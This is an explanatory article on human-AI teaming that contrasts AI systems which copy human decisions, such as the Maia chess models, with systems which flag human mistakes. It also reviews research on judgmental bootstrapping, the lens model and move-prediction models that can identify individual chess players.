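# AI partners that copy human decisions or flag human mistakes

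## Two ways an AI can work with a person who decides

Human-AI teaming is the study of people and AI systems working on the same task toward a common goal. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2021), written by a committee of researchers for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, defines a human-AI team as one or more people and one or more AI systems that have to collaborate and coordinate to complete a task. The committee counts a map as a tool, even when a soldier relies heavily on it, because the map has no role of its own in the task. An AI that reads a doctor's draft diagnosis and comments on it comes closer to the definition, since each side's work depends on the other's.

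Hughes and Habli (2026) point out in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* that even the longer definitions are abstract, and that a researcher could not easily use them to tell an AI teammate from a tool. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman would drop the word "teammate" because it may mislead users about what they are getting. The National Academies committee kept the word because it draws attention to coordination, but said that teammates do not need equal authority. In its view, the person should generally be in charge, because people carry the legal and moral responsibility and perform better when they stay engaged.

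The AI's job matters more than its label. In *Who Does What?*, Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026) sorted 113 papers on decision-making with large language models and described 17 recurring roles. As a "user aligner", the model produces the output that best fits a particular user's preferences. As a "second opinion" or "counterargument", it offers another view of the case or argues for an alternative, often after the person has recorded a choice.

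A copying agent is an AI built to make the choice that a particular person, or people of a particular kind, would make. One example is Maia, a family of chess models that learned from human games. A flagging agent draws a person's attention to a decision that looks wrong or improvable, as AI Consult does for clinicians in Kenya.

### One chess move, two partners

Chess illustrates both ways well because a player's options are limited and the record shows exactly which one the player took. For example, a beginner is playing Black in a practice game, and White has moved the queen to h5 and a bishop to c4. Both pieces attack f7, the square diagonally next to Black's king, and White threatens to capture the pawn there with checkmate. The beginner notices that a knight on f6 would attack the white queen, and reaches for the knight. That move would allow the checkmate because it doesn't protect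 f7.

A copying agent standing in for this beginner receives the position and perhaps the beginner's rating and earlier games. It uses patterns from past human play to estimate how likely the beginner is to play each legal move, then outputs the most likely one. If it works well, it moves the knight to f6 and loses, just as the beginner would have.

A flagging agent receives the position and the move the beginner intends. It checks the move using something independent of the beginner's habits, in this case a chess engine (a program that searches for the strongest move). The engine finds the checkmate, and the agent warns the beginner, who can reconsider the knight move or ignore the warning and lose.

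### Would choose, should choose, and the AI's own choice

The warning does not specify what the beginner should play instead. Several moves stop the checkmate. Moving a pawn to g6 blocks the white queen's diagonal and attacks the queen, but the queen can move to f3 and renew the threat, so Black must find a second defence. Moving the queen to e7 gives f7 lasting protection, but blocks one of Black's own bishops. Suppose the engine prefers the pawn move. The renewed threat is not a problem for the engine, since it will find the second defence. For a beginner who has just overlooked the same threat, the queen move may well be better advice.

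So three different moves are in play, and each answers a different question.

| Question | Move in the example | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| What would this player choose? | Knight to f6 | The player's record, or that of similar players |
| What should this player choose? | Queen to e7 | The likely result if this player also makes the moves that follow |
| What would the AI alone choose? | Pawn to g6 | The likely result if the engine makes the moves that follow |

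The last two rows are easy to confuse. Engines recommend the moves they would play, which are not always the moves an average player should play, according to Maia Chess' *Introducing Maia* (2020). *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) describes the familiar problem of players who borrow a move from an engine and then cannot follow it up. The engine's numerical evaluation of a position has the same weakness. According to *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025), a player can realize the advantage it shows only by playing a precise sequence of optimal moves.

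The distinction also applies to other work. An AI that learned from a large hospital's records may recommend a scan that a rural clinic has no machine to perform. The recommendation could be right for the hospital but useless to the rural clinician.

### What copying is for

People build copies for several reasons, which call for somewhat different copies. The most obvious reason is delegation, where an AI makes a decision in a person's place. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025) note in *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* that people may welcome handing over some of their decisions, but that an AI cannot carry full responsibility for what it does. People who delegate therefore still have to answer for the result, which is a good reason to want an AI that chooses much as they would.

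Another aim is consistency. A doctor may treat two nearly identical patients differently because one came in at the end of a long day. Olivier Sibony, who studies decision-making, points out in McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise* that an algorithm returns the same judgment until someone changes it. An AI that copies a person's decisions for the sake of consistency should leave out the person's day-to-day variation.

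A chess player who wants a realistic practice partner needs one that makes the kinds of mistakes people make. Maia Chess describes the older approach, which limited how many moves ahead a strong engine could look. This made the engine a weaker opponent, but not necessarily a human-like one. People need the same kind of partner wherever they train against others, as in negotiation.

Another system can also use a copying agent to forecast a person's decisions. Hamade and colleagues work with a chess variant called "hand and brain", in which one partner names a type of piece and the other chooses which piece of that type to move and where. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that when he names the piece for a weaker partner, he often passes over the best move for one that suits the partner better. To do this, he has to anticipate what the partner will play. An AI that names the piece has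 to do the same, and a copying agent can supply the prediction without making any decisions itself. *Otter* (2026), which presents another model of human chess play, lists coaching and detecting cheats as further uses for such predictions.

### What flagging is for

An older name for flagging is critiquing. *Introducing expert critiquing systems* (Hagglund, 1993) defines a critiquing system by its order of work. The user first proposes a decision, and the system then reviews it, points out risks and suggests improvements. Ordinary expert systems of the period went straight to a recommendation. A critiquing system waited for the user's proposal even when it could have produced its own solution, so that the user kept control of the decision.

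The main goal of a flagging agent is to catch a person's mistakes without taking the decision away from them. The mistake may be a wrong dose typed in a hurry, or it may come from a gap in knowledge that the person is unaware of. Hagglund mentions a hospital system called HELP, which monitored treatment decisions and issued an alert when it detected a contraindication, a reason why a particular patient should not have a particular treatment. Such a system has to recognize certain bad treatments but doesn't have to identify the best one, so a flagging agent can be useful in areas where nobody would trust it to decide alone.

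Hagglund thought flagging agents were typically harder to build than systems that simply recommend, because users can propose all sorts of things and the system must respond sensibly to each. He described two kinds. An analytical critic examines features of the proposal itself, as HELP did. A differential critic compares the proposal with a correct or standard solution and comments on the difference.

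The differential method has trouble with cases like the two sound chess moves. If the standard solution is the engine's pawn move, a crude critic will also object to the queen move, even though it is good. *Engineering expert critics for cooperative systems* (Silverman, 1993) therefore adds a step. After the critic finds the differences between the user's solution and the machine's, it decides whether a difference is worth interrupting the user.

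### Bias, noise and the limits of a copy

Even an AI that accurately copies how a person decides needs help to notice when that person decides badly. Separating two kinds of error helps explain why.

Noise is unsystematic scatter in a person's judgments of similar cases. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's *Noise* (2021) gives the example of a doctor who decides differently in the morning than in the afternoon. Bias is error that recurs in the same direction, such as the tendency to underestimate how long a kitchen renovation will take. Suppose a renovation takes ten weeks, and the homeowner's estimates on three separate days are six, seven and eight weeks. The average estimate is seven weeks, so the bias is an underestimate of three weeks, and the noise is the spread of the estimates around seven.

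The two add up in a simple way. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, give the formula:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

For the homeowner the squared errors are 16, 9 and 4, which average about 9.67. Bias accounts for 9 of that and noise for the remaining 0.67, so a person who eliminated the noise entirely would still have an average squared error of 9.

Usage varies a little. Kahneman and colleagues look at whole organizations, so they count a lasting difference between two judges as part of the organization's noise. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, looks at the individual evaluator and calls everything that stays with that evaluator bias. For an AI that copies one person, the second usage is the more convenient. Put simply, Arbuzov treats each judgment as the sum of three things:

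judgment = true quality + the judge's bias + noise

When the same judge judges the same case repeatedly, each judgment has the same bias but new, independent noise. Averaging *k* of these judgments therefore reduces the variance of the noise to 1/*k* of its original size and leaves the bias unchanged.

A copying agent does something similar when it learns from many of a person's decisions. The random variation tends to average out, and the regular part remains. Suppose the beginner meets the position above ten times, and plays the losing knight move seven times and the queen move three times. A copy that always outputs the most probable move will play the knight every time, so it makes the mistake more often than the person does. For another beginner with the proportions reversed, the same method yields a copy that always defends correctly. The method treats both cases the same way because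 it keeps whatever the person does most often, and the records of the person's choices do not show whether that move is good.

In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues on the Maia team similarly compare playing against one of their models to playing against a committee of players at a given level. They say the players' idiosyncratic mistakes tend to average out, but plenty of human-like blunders remain.

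The usual measure of a copy, the match rate, does not reveal this problem. It is the share of cases in which the copy picks the same option as the person. The copy that always moves the knight has a match rate of 70 percent over the first beginner's ten games. No copy that always makes the same move in this position can do better, because the player is not consistent. A copy that chose moves at random in the same proportions as the player would look more lifelike over many games, but it would match only 58 percent of single moves on average (0.7² + 0.3²). Neither figure measures whether the moves were good.

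One could still use a copy to flag departures from habit. A warning would help if a player who nearly always defends correctly suddenly reaches for the knight. But the same rule would also interrupt a player who nearly always blunders but this time finds the right move. To tell these situations apart, a flagging agent needs a reference standard, which is whatever its builders use to judge a decision right or wrong. The standard has to come from outside the person. In chess it can be an engine or, as here, the rules of the game. In medicine it might be a treatment guideline, the opinion of a panel of specialists, or what later happened to the patient.

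An outside standard can be wrong. Specialists who trained together may share a bias, and Sibony warns that algorithms can inherit the biases of the human judgments behind them. Still, a copy and a standard can work well together. Ashton Anderson of the Maia team told the University of Toronto that a personalized model could point out the mistakes a player makes often enough for the model to predict. The model copies the player to predict the move, and a separate standard has to establish that the move is a mistake.

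### Relying on the AI, and doing better together

Over-reliance means following an AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance means ignoring it when it is right. The beginner over-relies if a mistaken warning makes them abandon the sound queen move for a losing one, and under-relies if they dismiss a correct warning about the knight and get checkmated. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes both from trust, which is an attitude. A person can distrust a system and follow it anyway, for instance when there is no time to check.

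*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) measures reliance by recording the person's initial decision, then the AI's advice, then the person's final decision. Over-reliance shows up when the person changes a correct initial decision after wrong advice. When the initial decision already agrees with the advice, there is no way to tell whether the person relied on the AI. Flagging suits this kind of measurement because the person commits to a choice before the AI responds.

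The most ambitious goal for a partnership is complementarity, in which human and AI together do better than either does alone. Suppose a player finds a good move in 60 of 100 test positions, an engine finds one in 90, and the player with the engine's warnings finds one in 80. The warnings helped the player, but the engine alone did better. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026) calls this augmentation and reserves "synergy" for cases where the pair does better than both the person and the AI alone, which here would take a joint score above 90. To tell augmentation from synergy, a study has to measure the person alone, the AI alone and the two together.

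Sometimes the AI's solo score has no meaning. If the warnings are meant to teach the beginner to see the threat without help, success depends on how well the beginner plays after the warnings stop, and no engine score is comparable to that.

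## Why a simple model of a judge can beat the judge

The oldest copying agents are regression equations. In the 1960s, psychologists studying clinical diagnosis found that a weighted sum of a few test scores could reproduce a clinician's ratings fairly well. This sum often predicted the patient's actual condition better than the clinician did, even though it contained no information about which of the clinician's ratings were right.

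Researchers call this method judgmental bootstrapping because forecasters seem to lift themselves by their own bootstraps. In *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, Armstrong (2001) considers the name unfortunate because statisticians use "bootstrapping" to mean something else.

### Building the copy

The method starts with cues, the pieces of information a judge uses. For example, an admissions officer might rate applicants from 0 to 100. An analyst asks the officer which cues matter and expresses those cues as numbers, perhaps an average grade and a test score, both out of 100. The officer then rates many applicants. Armstrong suggests at least 20 invented applicants or more than 100 real ones. More real applicants are needed partly because their cues tend to rise and fall together, which makes it hard to tell which cue the officer is responding to.

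Next, the analyst fits a linear regression, which finds the weights that bring a weighted sum of the cues as close as possible to the officer's ratings. Suppose the result is:

rating = 5 + 0.6 × grades + 0.3 × test score

The equation can now take the officer's place. An applicant with grades of 80 and a test score of 70 gets 5 + 48 + 21 = 74. The officer may have given one such applicant 68 on a tiring Friday and another 79 the following Monday, but the equation gives both 74.

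An ordinary statistical forecast uses the same technique but fits the weights to what happened later, such as the applicants' grades at university, rather than to the officer's opinions. The main reason to use bootstrapping is that it needs no record of outcomes. Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970) describes a psychologist at a suicide prevention center who can reliably note each caller's sex, education, past suicide attempts and access to a weapon, but only occasionally learns what happened to them. When good outcome records exist, Armstrong recommends fitting the equation to those instead.

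### The lens model equation

The psychologist Egon Brunswik compared judgment to looking through a lens. The judge cannot see the outcome directly and has to infer it from the cues. Later researchers turned this picture into an equation. It uses two regressions on the same cues, one that predicts the judge's ratings and another that predicts the actual outcomes:

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Rs²)·√(1−Re²)

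Each letter stands for a correlation, which is 1 when two quantities rise and fall together perfectly, 0 when they have no linear relationship, and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises.

- r is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the judgments and the outcomes.
- Re is the predictability of the environment, or how closely the best weighted sum of the cues follows the outcomes.
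- Rs is how closely the best weighted sum of the cues follows the judge.
- G is the correlation between the two weighted sums. It is high when the judge weights the cues in roughly the way the outcomes call for.
- C is the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained. It is positive when the judge tends to depart from the weighted sum in the right direction, for instance because of a telling combination of symptoms or a fact that is not among the cues.

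Researchers usually call Rs "consistency", but a low value can mean either that the judge is noisy or that the judge is following a sensible rule that a weighted sum cannot express. C helps to tell these apart, because pure noise is unrelated to the outcome and so adds nothing to C.

The copy always applies the weighted sum exactly, so its Rs is 1. The second half of the equation then becomes zero, and the copy's accuracy is G·Re.

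Suppose that G = 0.8, Re = 0.7, Rs = 0.75 and C = 0. The judge's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.42, and the copy's is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The copy is more accurate because all of the judge's departures from the weighted sum were noise. Now suppose that many of those departures reflected real knowledge, so that C = 0.5. The second half of the equation adds about 0.24, which raises the judge's accuracy to about 0.66, while the copy's stays at 0.56. With the same G, Re and Rs, the two are equally accurate when C is about 0.3.

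Copying thus loses any valid knowledge that the model cannot express. As in the chess example, it also removes noise and keeps bias. If the judge gives too much weight to a useless cue, G falls, and G limits the copy as much as the judge. A constant error does not show up in the equation, because it does not change a correlation. A copy of the homeowner who underestimates every renovation by three weeks would make the same error, and r would be no lower.

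The copy can therefore beat the judge only if it doesn't match the judge perfectly. If Rs were 1, the two would make identical predictions. This is another reason that a high match rate, or its equivalent for numerical ratings, is a poor guide to whether a copy makes good decisions.

### Clinicians against their own models

Goldberg tested the idea on ratings by 29 clinical psychologists, who had each read the test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients and rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. (Roughly, psychotic patients had lost contact with reality and neurotic patients had not.) Each profile consisted of 11 scores from the MMPI, a standard personality questionnaire. The task looked unfavorable to simple equations because clinicians believed that the pattern of the scores mattered and that adding them up would miss it. Each patient's actual diagnosis counted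 as the correct answer.

The average clinician's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the average model's had 0.31. The gain was small, but 86 percent of the models were more accurate than the clinicians they copied. To check that the models worked on new cases, Goldberg also built them from some of the profiles and tested them on the rest. Models built from half the profiles were still more accurate than the clinicians in 86 percent of the comparisons, and models built from only a tenth were more accurate in 72 percent.

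The lens model equation shows where the gain came from. On average, G was 0.68, Re was 0.46, Rs was 0.77 and C was 0.08. Perfect consistency raised the copy's accuracy by about 0.07, and losing the clinicians' other knowledge lowered it by about 0.05. So the clinicians did know something that the equations missed, but their noise lowered their accuracy slightly more than this knowledge raised it.

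Goldberg also averaged the ratings of all 29 clinicians. This average correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, but a model of it correlated only 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the noise, so modeling could remove little more, and it still lost some valid knowledge. Few hospitals could have 29 psychologists rate every patient. An equation fitted directly to the diagnoses did better than any of these, at 0.46.

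### Random weights do about as well

In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes (1972) wrote "I was wrong" and withdrew an argument he had made a year earlier. He had argued that the copy beats the expert because it captures the expert's sound principles and leaves out the headaches and boredom.

A new comparison changed his mind. An equation that copies a judge is perfectly consistent, but so is any other equation. Dawes had an assistant generate 10,000 equations for each of several prediction tasks, with weights drawn at random. The only constraint was that each cue had to count in the right direction, so that better grades, for example, always raised the prediction. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* later reported the results for five tasks as average correlations with the true outcomes.

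| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's clinicians) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Graduate students' grades, predicted by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Graduate students' grades, predicted by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of students, predicted by an admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
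| Value of ellipses, by a formula the experimenters chose | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The random equations beat the human judges in four of the five tasks and tied in the fifth. They also beat the models of the judges in three tasks. Giving every cue the same weight worked even better.

Predictions change little when the weights on the cues change. Suppose two unrelated cues, X and Y, have the same spread, and the ideal prediction is 2X + Y. Someone who gets the weights backwards and uses X + 2Y will still make predictions that correlate 0.8 with the ideal ones. Equal weights, X + Y, raise the correlation to about 0.95. Getting the direction of a cue wrong lowers the correlation far more.

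A copy may beat its judge only because it is more consistent, so its win does not establish that it has captured the judge's expertise. To support that claim, the copy must also beat equations whose weights were not derived from the judge. An equation with equal weights beat the models of the judges in all five tasks. The models did clearly beat random weights in the ellipse task, where people were told the correct value after every trial, so their weights may have reflected something they had learned.

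Experts are still needed to choose the cues and decide which way each one points. Dawes concluded that people are good at this and bad at combining the cues afterwards. In one study he cites, pathologists scored features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, then rated the overall severity of each. Their overall ratings did not predict how long patients lived, but a regression on their feature scores did.

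*Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency* (Yu and Kuncel, 2020) provides more recent support from hiring, using three datasets covering 847 candidates for management jobs. Psychologists had rated each candidate on seven dimensions, such as leadership and communication, and combined those ratings into one overall rating. Yu and Kuncel combined the same seven ratings using random positive weights, repeated this 10,000 times, and compared the results with supervisors' ratings of job performance. Random weights reliably predicted performance better than the psychologists did, as long as the same weights were used for every candidate. In two of the three datasets, the psychologists' accuracy was within the range produced by drawing new random weights for each candidate.

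### When consistency makes things worse

The pathologists' case also shows the danger of copying. A model of their overall ratings would have been about as useless as the ratings themselves, because the pathologists weighted the features poorly, and applying the same weights more consistently could not have fixed that.

Armstrong describes a similar case in which 15 psychiatrists predicted which of 40 patients would become violent. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.49 with how suspicious the patients seemed, but suspiciousness had almost no correlation with actual assaults (−0.03). A model that copies these psychiatrists would rate suspicious patients as more dangerous every time. Copying several judges at once does not correct a misconception they all share.

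If a judge's weights point the wrong way overall, noise helps. With G = −0.2 and the other values from the earlier example (including C = 0), the judge's accuracy is about −0.11 and the copy's is −0.14. Armstrong argues, for example, that peer reviewers are biased against surprising findings, so researchers with such findings should hope that their reviewers are unreliable.

A copy can at least make a bias visible, because people can read its weights. In a study from 1917, experts rated 500 ears of corn to predict the size of the crop. A later model of their ratings showed how much weight they gave to the length of the ear, but it took data on the actual yield to show that this was too much.

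### How much copying helps

Reviews of this research agree that copying usually helps, but not by much. Armstrong found that copies were more accurate than unaided experts in eight of eleven comparisons, less accurate in one and equally accurate in two. Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, concluded that copying will improve judgments slightly under almost any realistic conditions, so people could apply it blindly where outcome data are missing. That seems too confident for any single judge, because without outcomes nobody can check that G is positive or that C is small.

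*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) gathered results from 259 task settings, most of them in laboratories. The judges' average accuracy was 0.55, against an estimated 0.64 for their copies. The copies' advantage was larger when outcomes were more predictable and judges less consistent. It was smaller when judges were experienced or had to find the cues themselves instead of being given them. Average C was 0.03 for novices and 0.17 for experts, which suggests that experts more often know things that a linear copy leaves out.

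Most of these studies gave the judge and the equation the same numbers. A doctor who can see and question the patient may have a larger advantage over a copy than the studies suggest.

Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, looked only at tasks resembling real decisions and left out studies that gave judges feedback. The 35 studies they included covered 52 tasks, and copies did better than judges in 42 of them. The average gain in correlation was 0.07, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.13. The gain was 0.12 for novices (0.03 to 0.20) and 0.03 for experts (−0.07 to 0.10), so the true average for experts could be zero. The intervals for medicine, business, education and psychology also included zero.

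Even the difference between novices and experts is uncertain. When Kaufmann and Wittmann corrected a subset of the studies for measurement error and similar problems, the overall gain rose to 0.23, and experts now gained more than novices (0.22 against 0.17). Only one study, on weather forecasting, had compared experts and novices on the same tasks, and it found no gain from copying.

How well a copy performs also depends partly on how its builder sets up the equation. Dawes discusses a study in which 43 loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74 percent of the time and their copies 72 percent, which made this the only published failure of bootstrapping he knew of. But some of the financial ratios had very lopsided distributions, and after another researcher rescaled them, 72 percent of the copies beat their officers. Neural networks trained on human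 choices can express much more than a weighted sum.

*Improving out-of-population prediction* (Hardy, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test, with an analysis plan registered in advance. In the test, 1,440 people in the United States estimated the average high temperature in each month of the year for three cities: one in the US, one elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere and one in the Southern Hemisphere. Half of the participants first chose a large US city and saw its temperatures as a guide. The researchers then replaced each person's 12 estimates for a city with a smooth curve fitted to them.

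The curves reduced the average error by 0.75°F for people without the guide and by 0.63°F for people with it. The average errors were 16.1°F and 12.7°F, so the reduction was about 5 percent in both groups. The curves helped most with the Southern Hemisphere cities, which were the hardest, and had no clear effect for US cities. Few of the participants were experts. Each curve replaced estimates the person had already made, so the experiment did not test whether a copy can replace the person on new cases.

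The guide reduced the average error by 3.4°F, considerably more than copying did. It added outside information, which a copy cannot do. Someone who forgets that July is in winter in Sydney will enter a hot July and a cool January, and a smooth curve through those estimates will still have the seasons backwards.

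## Predicting the choices of individual players from large records

A weighted sum is too simple to predict a chess move because the value of each piece depends on where the others stand. A neural network can learn these dependencies. It needs far more examples than the 861 profiles that Goldberg's clinicians rated, but chess players produce billions of moves it can train on.

Chess is an extreme case of a constrained setting, a task with a limited set of options and a clear record of each choice. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, give three reasons for using it to study how well an AI can copy people. Online platforms record every position, the move the player chose and how long it took. The players range from beginners to world champions, and each has a rating that measures skill. Finally, engines have been stronger than any human since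 about 2005, so their playing strength need not limit how well they copy even the best player. Most of this research uses games from Lichess, a free platform where a typical player is rated about 1500. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about three games in four.

### Weaker engines do not play like weaker people

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested whether the older approach of shortening an engine's search produces human-like play. They limited Stockfish, the leading engine, to depths of 1 to 15 half-moves (single moves by one player) and compared its choices with those of people in nine rating bands from 1100 to 1900, using about 500,000 positions per band. They left out each player's first five moves, which people often know by heart, and moves by players with under 30 seconds left.

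The Stockfish versions matched between 33 and 41 percent of human moves. The match rate of every version, including the shallow ones, rose with the rating of the players. One of the strongest versions predicted even fairly weak players best, which suggests that a weakened engine does not play like a weak player.

Leela, an engine that learns by playing against itself, did somewhat better. Researchers can weaken it by using a version saved early in its training. The best version matched 46 percent of players' moves, but none did much better at one skill level than at another. One matched about 40 percent whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. Engines weakened by either method lose as often as beginners but make different mistakes.

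### Maia learns from human games

Maia uses the same kind of network as Leela but is trained to predict human moves. For each position from a human game, training raises the probability that the network gives to the move the person played. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained nine versions, one for each rating band, on 12 million games each.

Leela's network suggests promising moves, and a search then checks where they lead. Maia omits the search. Adding one lowered the match rate by 5 to 10 percentage points, presumably because it rules out moves whose flaws the human player missed. Giving Maia the previous six moves by each player raised the match rate by about 3 points.

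Maia's highest match rate with human moves was 52.9 percent. Its lowest was 46 percent, when the version trained on 1900-rated players predicted the moves of 1100-rated players, and this equaled the best result of any other engine. Each version was most accurate for players near the rating band it was trained on, usually one band higher. The upward shift may occur because stronger players make more good moves, which are easier to predict than bad ones. Maia predicted even serious mistakes better than Leela did. The researchers also trained a separate network to predict when a player was about to make a serious mistake.

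### One model for every skill level

Nine separate networks can make inconsistent predictions. In the same position, the network for 1300-rated players might predict the right move, the 1400 network might predict a mistake, and the 1500 network might predict the right move again. People rarely improve that way, so the predictions are of little use to a coach who wants to show a student what to learn next.

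*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine networks with one that receives the rating categories of both players. It learns an embedding for each category, a list of numbers that changes how much attention the network gives to different features of the position. To test for consistency, the researchers kept each position fixed and raised the rating step by step. The probability of the correct move rose at every step in 27 percent of positions, compared with about 1 percent for the original Maia. The researchers had chosen not to force this pattern, since real players may not always follow it.

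*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents Maia-3, a transformer, which is the type of network behind large language models. A language model splits text into units called tokens and learns how they relate to each other. Maia-3 treats each of the board's 64 squares as a token. An added component helps it learn the geometry of chess, where opposite corners can be closely connected because a bishop can travel between them.

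Maia-3 also drops the rating categories. It learns one embedding for a rating of 0 and another for a rating of 5000, and blends them for everyone in between:

embedding for rating *k* = (1 − *k*/5000) × weak + (*k*/5000) × strong

A player rated 1500 therefore gets 70 percent of the weak embedding and 30 percent of the strong one.

Monroe and colleagues compared several models on the same 884,049 positions from blitz games, in which each player has a few minutes for the whole game. The models included Allie, a rival from another group, and GPT-3.5, an older general-purpose language model from OpenAI.

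| Model | Parameters | Match rate |
|---|---|---|
| Maia (version closest to the player's rating) | 92 million in all | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | 53.7% |
| Maia-3, smallest version | 5 million | 55.4% |
| Allie, with search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, largest version | 79 million | 57.1% |

Size does not explain the ranking. Part of Maia-3's lead over Maia-2 comes from receiving the seven previous positions as well as the current one. Monroe and colleagues found that earlier positions helped substantially, and in *Otter* the last 20 moves raised the match rate by 5.24 points over a model that received only the position. Tang and colleagues had left earlier positions out of Maia-2 because they expected them to matter little, which now looks like a mistake.

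Since players are not consistent, no model can get close to 100 percent, and the remaining gap is smaller than it looks.

### The clock

The figures in the table exclude moves made in time trouble, and so does Maia-3's training data. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (Dziwniel and Lu, 2026) compared two nearly identical models, one trained with clock information and one without. Clock information raised the match rate by 0.73 points overall, and by 2.45 points when players had less than 5 percent of their time left.

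Clock information made more difference to the mistakes. When players were actually short of time, they blundered on 11.6 percent of moves. In the same positions, the model with the clock blundered on 11.4 percent and the model without it on 9.5 percent. Dziwniel and Lu then gave the model with the clock the same positions with false readings that showed plenty of time, and its blunder rate fell to 9.0 percent. Only the clock readings had changed, so they must have caused the drop. A practice partner without clock information therefore makes too few mistakes in positions where a human opponent would be short of time.

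A larger model by Dziwniel and Lu beat Maia-3 by 4.9 points in severe time trouble, but Maia-3 never trained on such positions. On the kind of positions it did train on, the lead was only 0.4 points.

### Matching a player's strength

A good practice partner should also be about as strong as the person it plays. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) introduces Allie, a chess AI designed to meet this goal. Allie processes a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model processes words. It predicts the next move, how long a person would think about it and whether they would resign. It then searches more deeply in positions where a person would think longer.

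The researchers tested several versions on Lichess, where 2,412 people played 7,483 games. The version that varied its search had an average skill gap of 49 rating points with players rated from 1000 to 2600, which means the stronger side should score about 57 percent. It was much closer in strength to opponents rated around 2500 than the version without search, even though search had raised the rate of matching human moves by only 0.2 points. Two versions can match human moves about equally often and still differ in strength, because a single bad move can lose a game.

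Search made the original Maia worse at predicting ordinary players, but it improves predictions of the very best. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) uses Stockfish to evaluate the 16 moves that Maia-3 rates most likely, and a small additional network then adjusts the probabilities. This raised the match rate from 60.1 to 66.1 percent for blitz players rated above 3000, but made almost no difference for those rated 2500 to 2600.

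Carlson also trained a version without the engine's evaluations, and it barely improved on Maia-3. The evaluations helped most where Maia-3's top prediction had a tactical flaw and the player avoided it. Elite players apparently calculate some things that Maia-3 cannot pick up from patterns alone. But the top group contained only 105 people, and between 76 and 98 percent of its raw data came from bots and accounts that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules. Carlson filtered these out because the model would otherwise have learned largely to copy engines.

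### Copying one person

The models described so far predict what players of a given strength tend to do. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) continued training a Maia model on a single player's games. For players with thousands of games, this raised the match rate by more than 4 points on average and improved predictions of both good moves and blunders. The researchers had doubted that individual players differ enough for this to help much.

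Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning to Imitate with Less* that the method helped only players with at least 5,000 games, and that with 1,000 games the personal model was worse than the general one. Playing 5,000 games takes about 1,000 hours, and fewer than 1 percent of Lichess players have played that many.

Maia4All needs about 20 games to model a new player. It starts with "prototype" players, who have long records and come from every skill level. Maia-2 trains on their games and learns a separate embedding for each of them. Another network then compares the new player's games with those of the prototypes and blends the embeddings of the most similar ones. Finally, the system adjusts only this blend to fit the new player's moves, which keeps it from simply memorizing the 20 games.

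With 20 games, Maia4All raised the match rate from 51.4 to 53.2 percent, or roughly two more correct predictions in every three games of about 40 moves each. With 500 games, the rate reached 53.7 percent. Most of its correct predictions for a player would also be correct for anyone of similar strength.

Models are harder to personalize to famous players. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) fitted Maia-2 to 16 leading players, including Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov, and the average match rate rose only from 45.0 to 45.5 percent. They argue that the match rate is a poor measure of style and propose comparing the overall distribution of a player's moves with the model's. By that measure, adding a search brought the models closer to the players, although it cut the match rate to 26.3 percent. The researchers acknowledge that search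 may just smooth out the distribution. A model that matches only about one in four of a player's moves may share some of the player's tendencies, but it can't be used to predict what the player would do.

Carlson's results support the same conclusion. Personal embeddings added only about 0.2 points to the match rate of the top players. Among players rated 1000 to 2500, the embeddings improved predictions most for the weakest. Carlson suggests that weaker players choose from a wider range of moves, so personal habits can influence their choices more.

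### Recognizing people by their moves

A model that predicts one person better than others can also identify who made a set of moves. McIlroy-Young and colleagues gave their personal models 100 games by an unnamed player and checked which model predicted the moves best. This method picked the right player from 400 candidates 98 percent of the time. It also worked with only the player's mistakes, or only the later parts of games, where positions are usually new. Maia4All's matching network needs fewer games. With about 20, it identified the right player among 1,100 candidates 89 percent of the time.

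This creates a privacy risk, since someone who plays under a second name may not stay anonymous. *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (2022), an earlier study of this problem, notes that the small amount of data required would probably surprise people who want to remain anonymous. The method is not specific to chess. If a hospital removes doctors' names from its treatment records, the doctors might still be identifiable by their decisions, though how easily would depend on the records.

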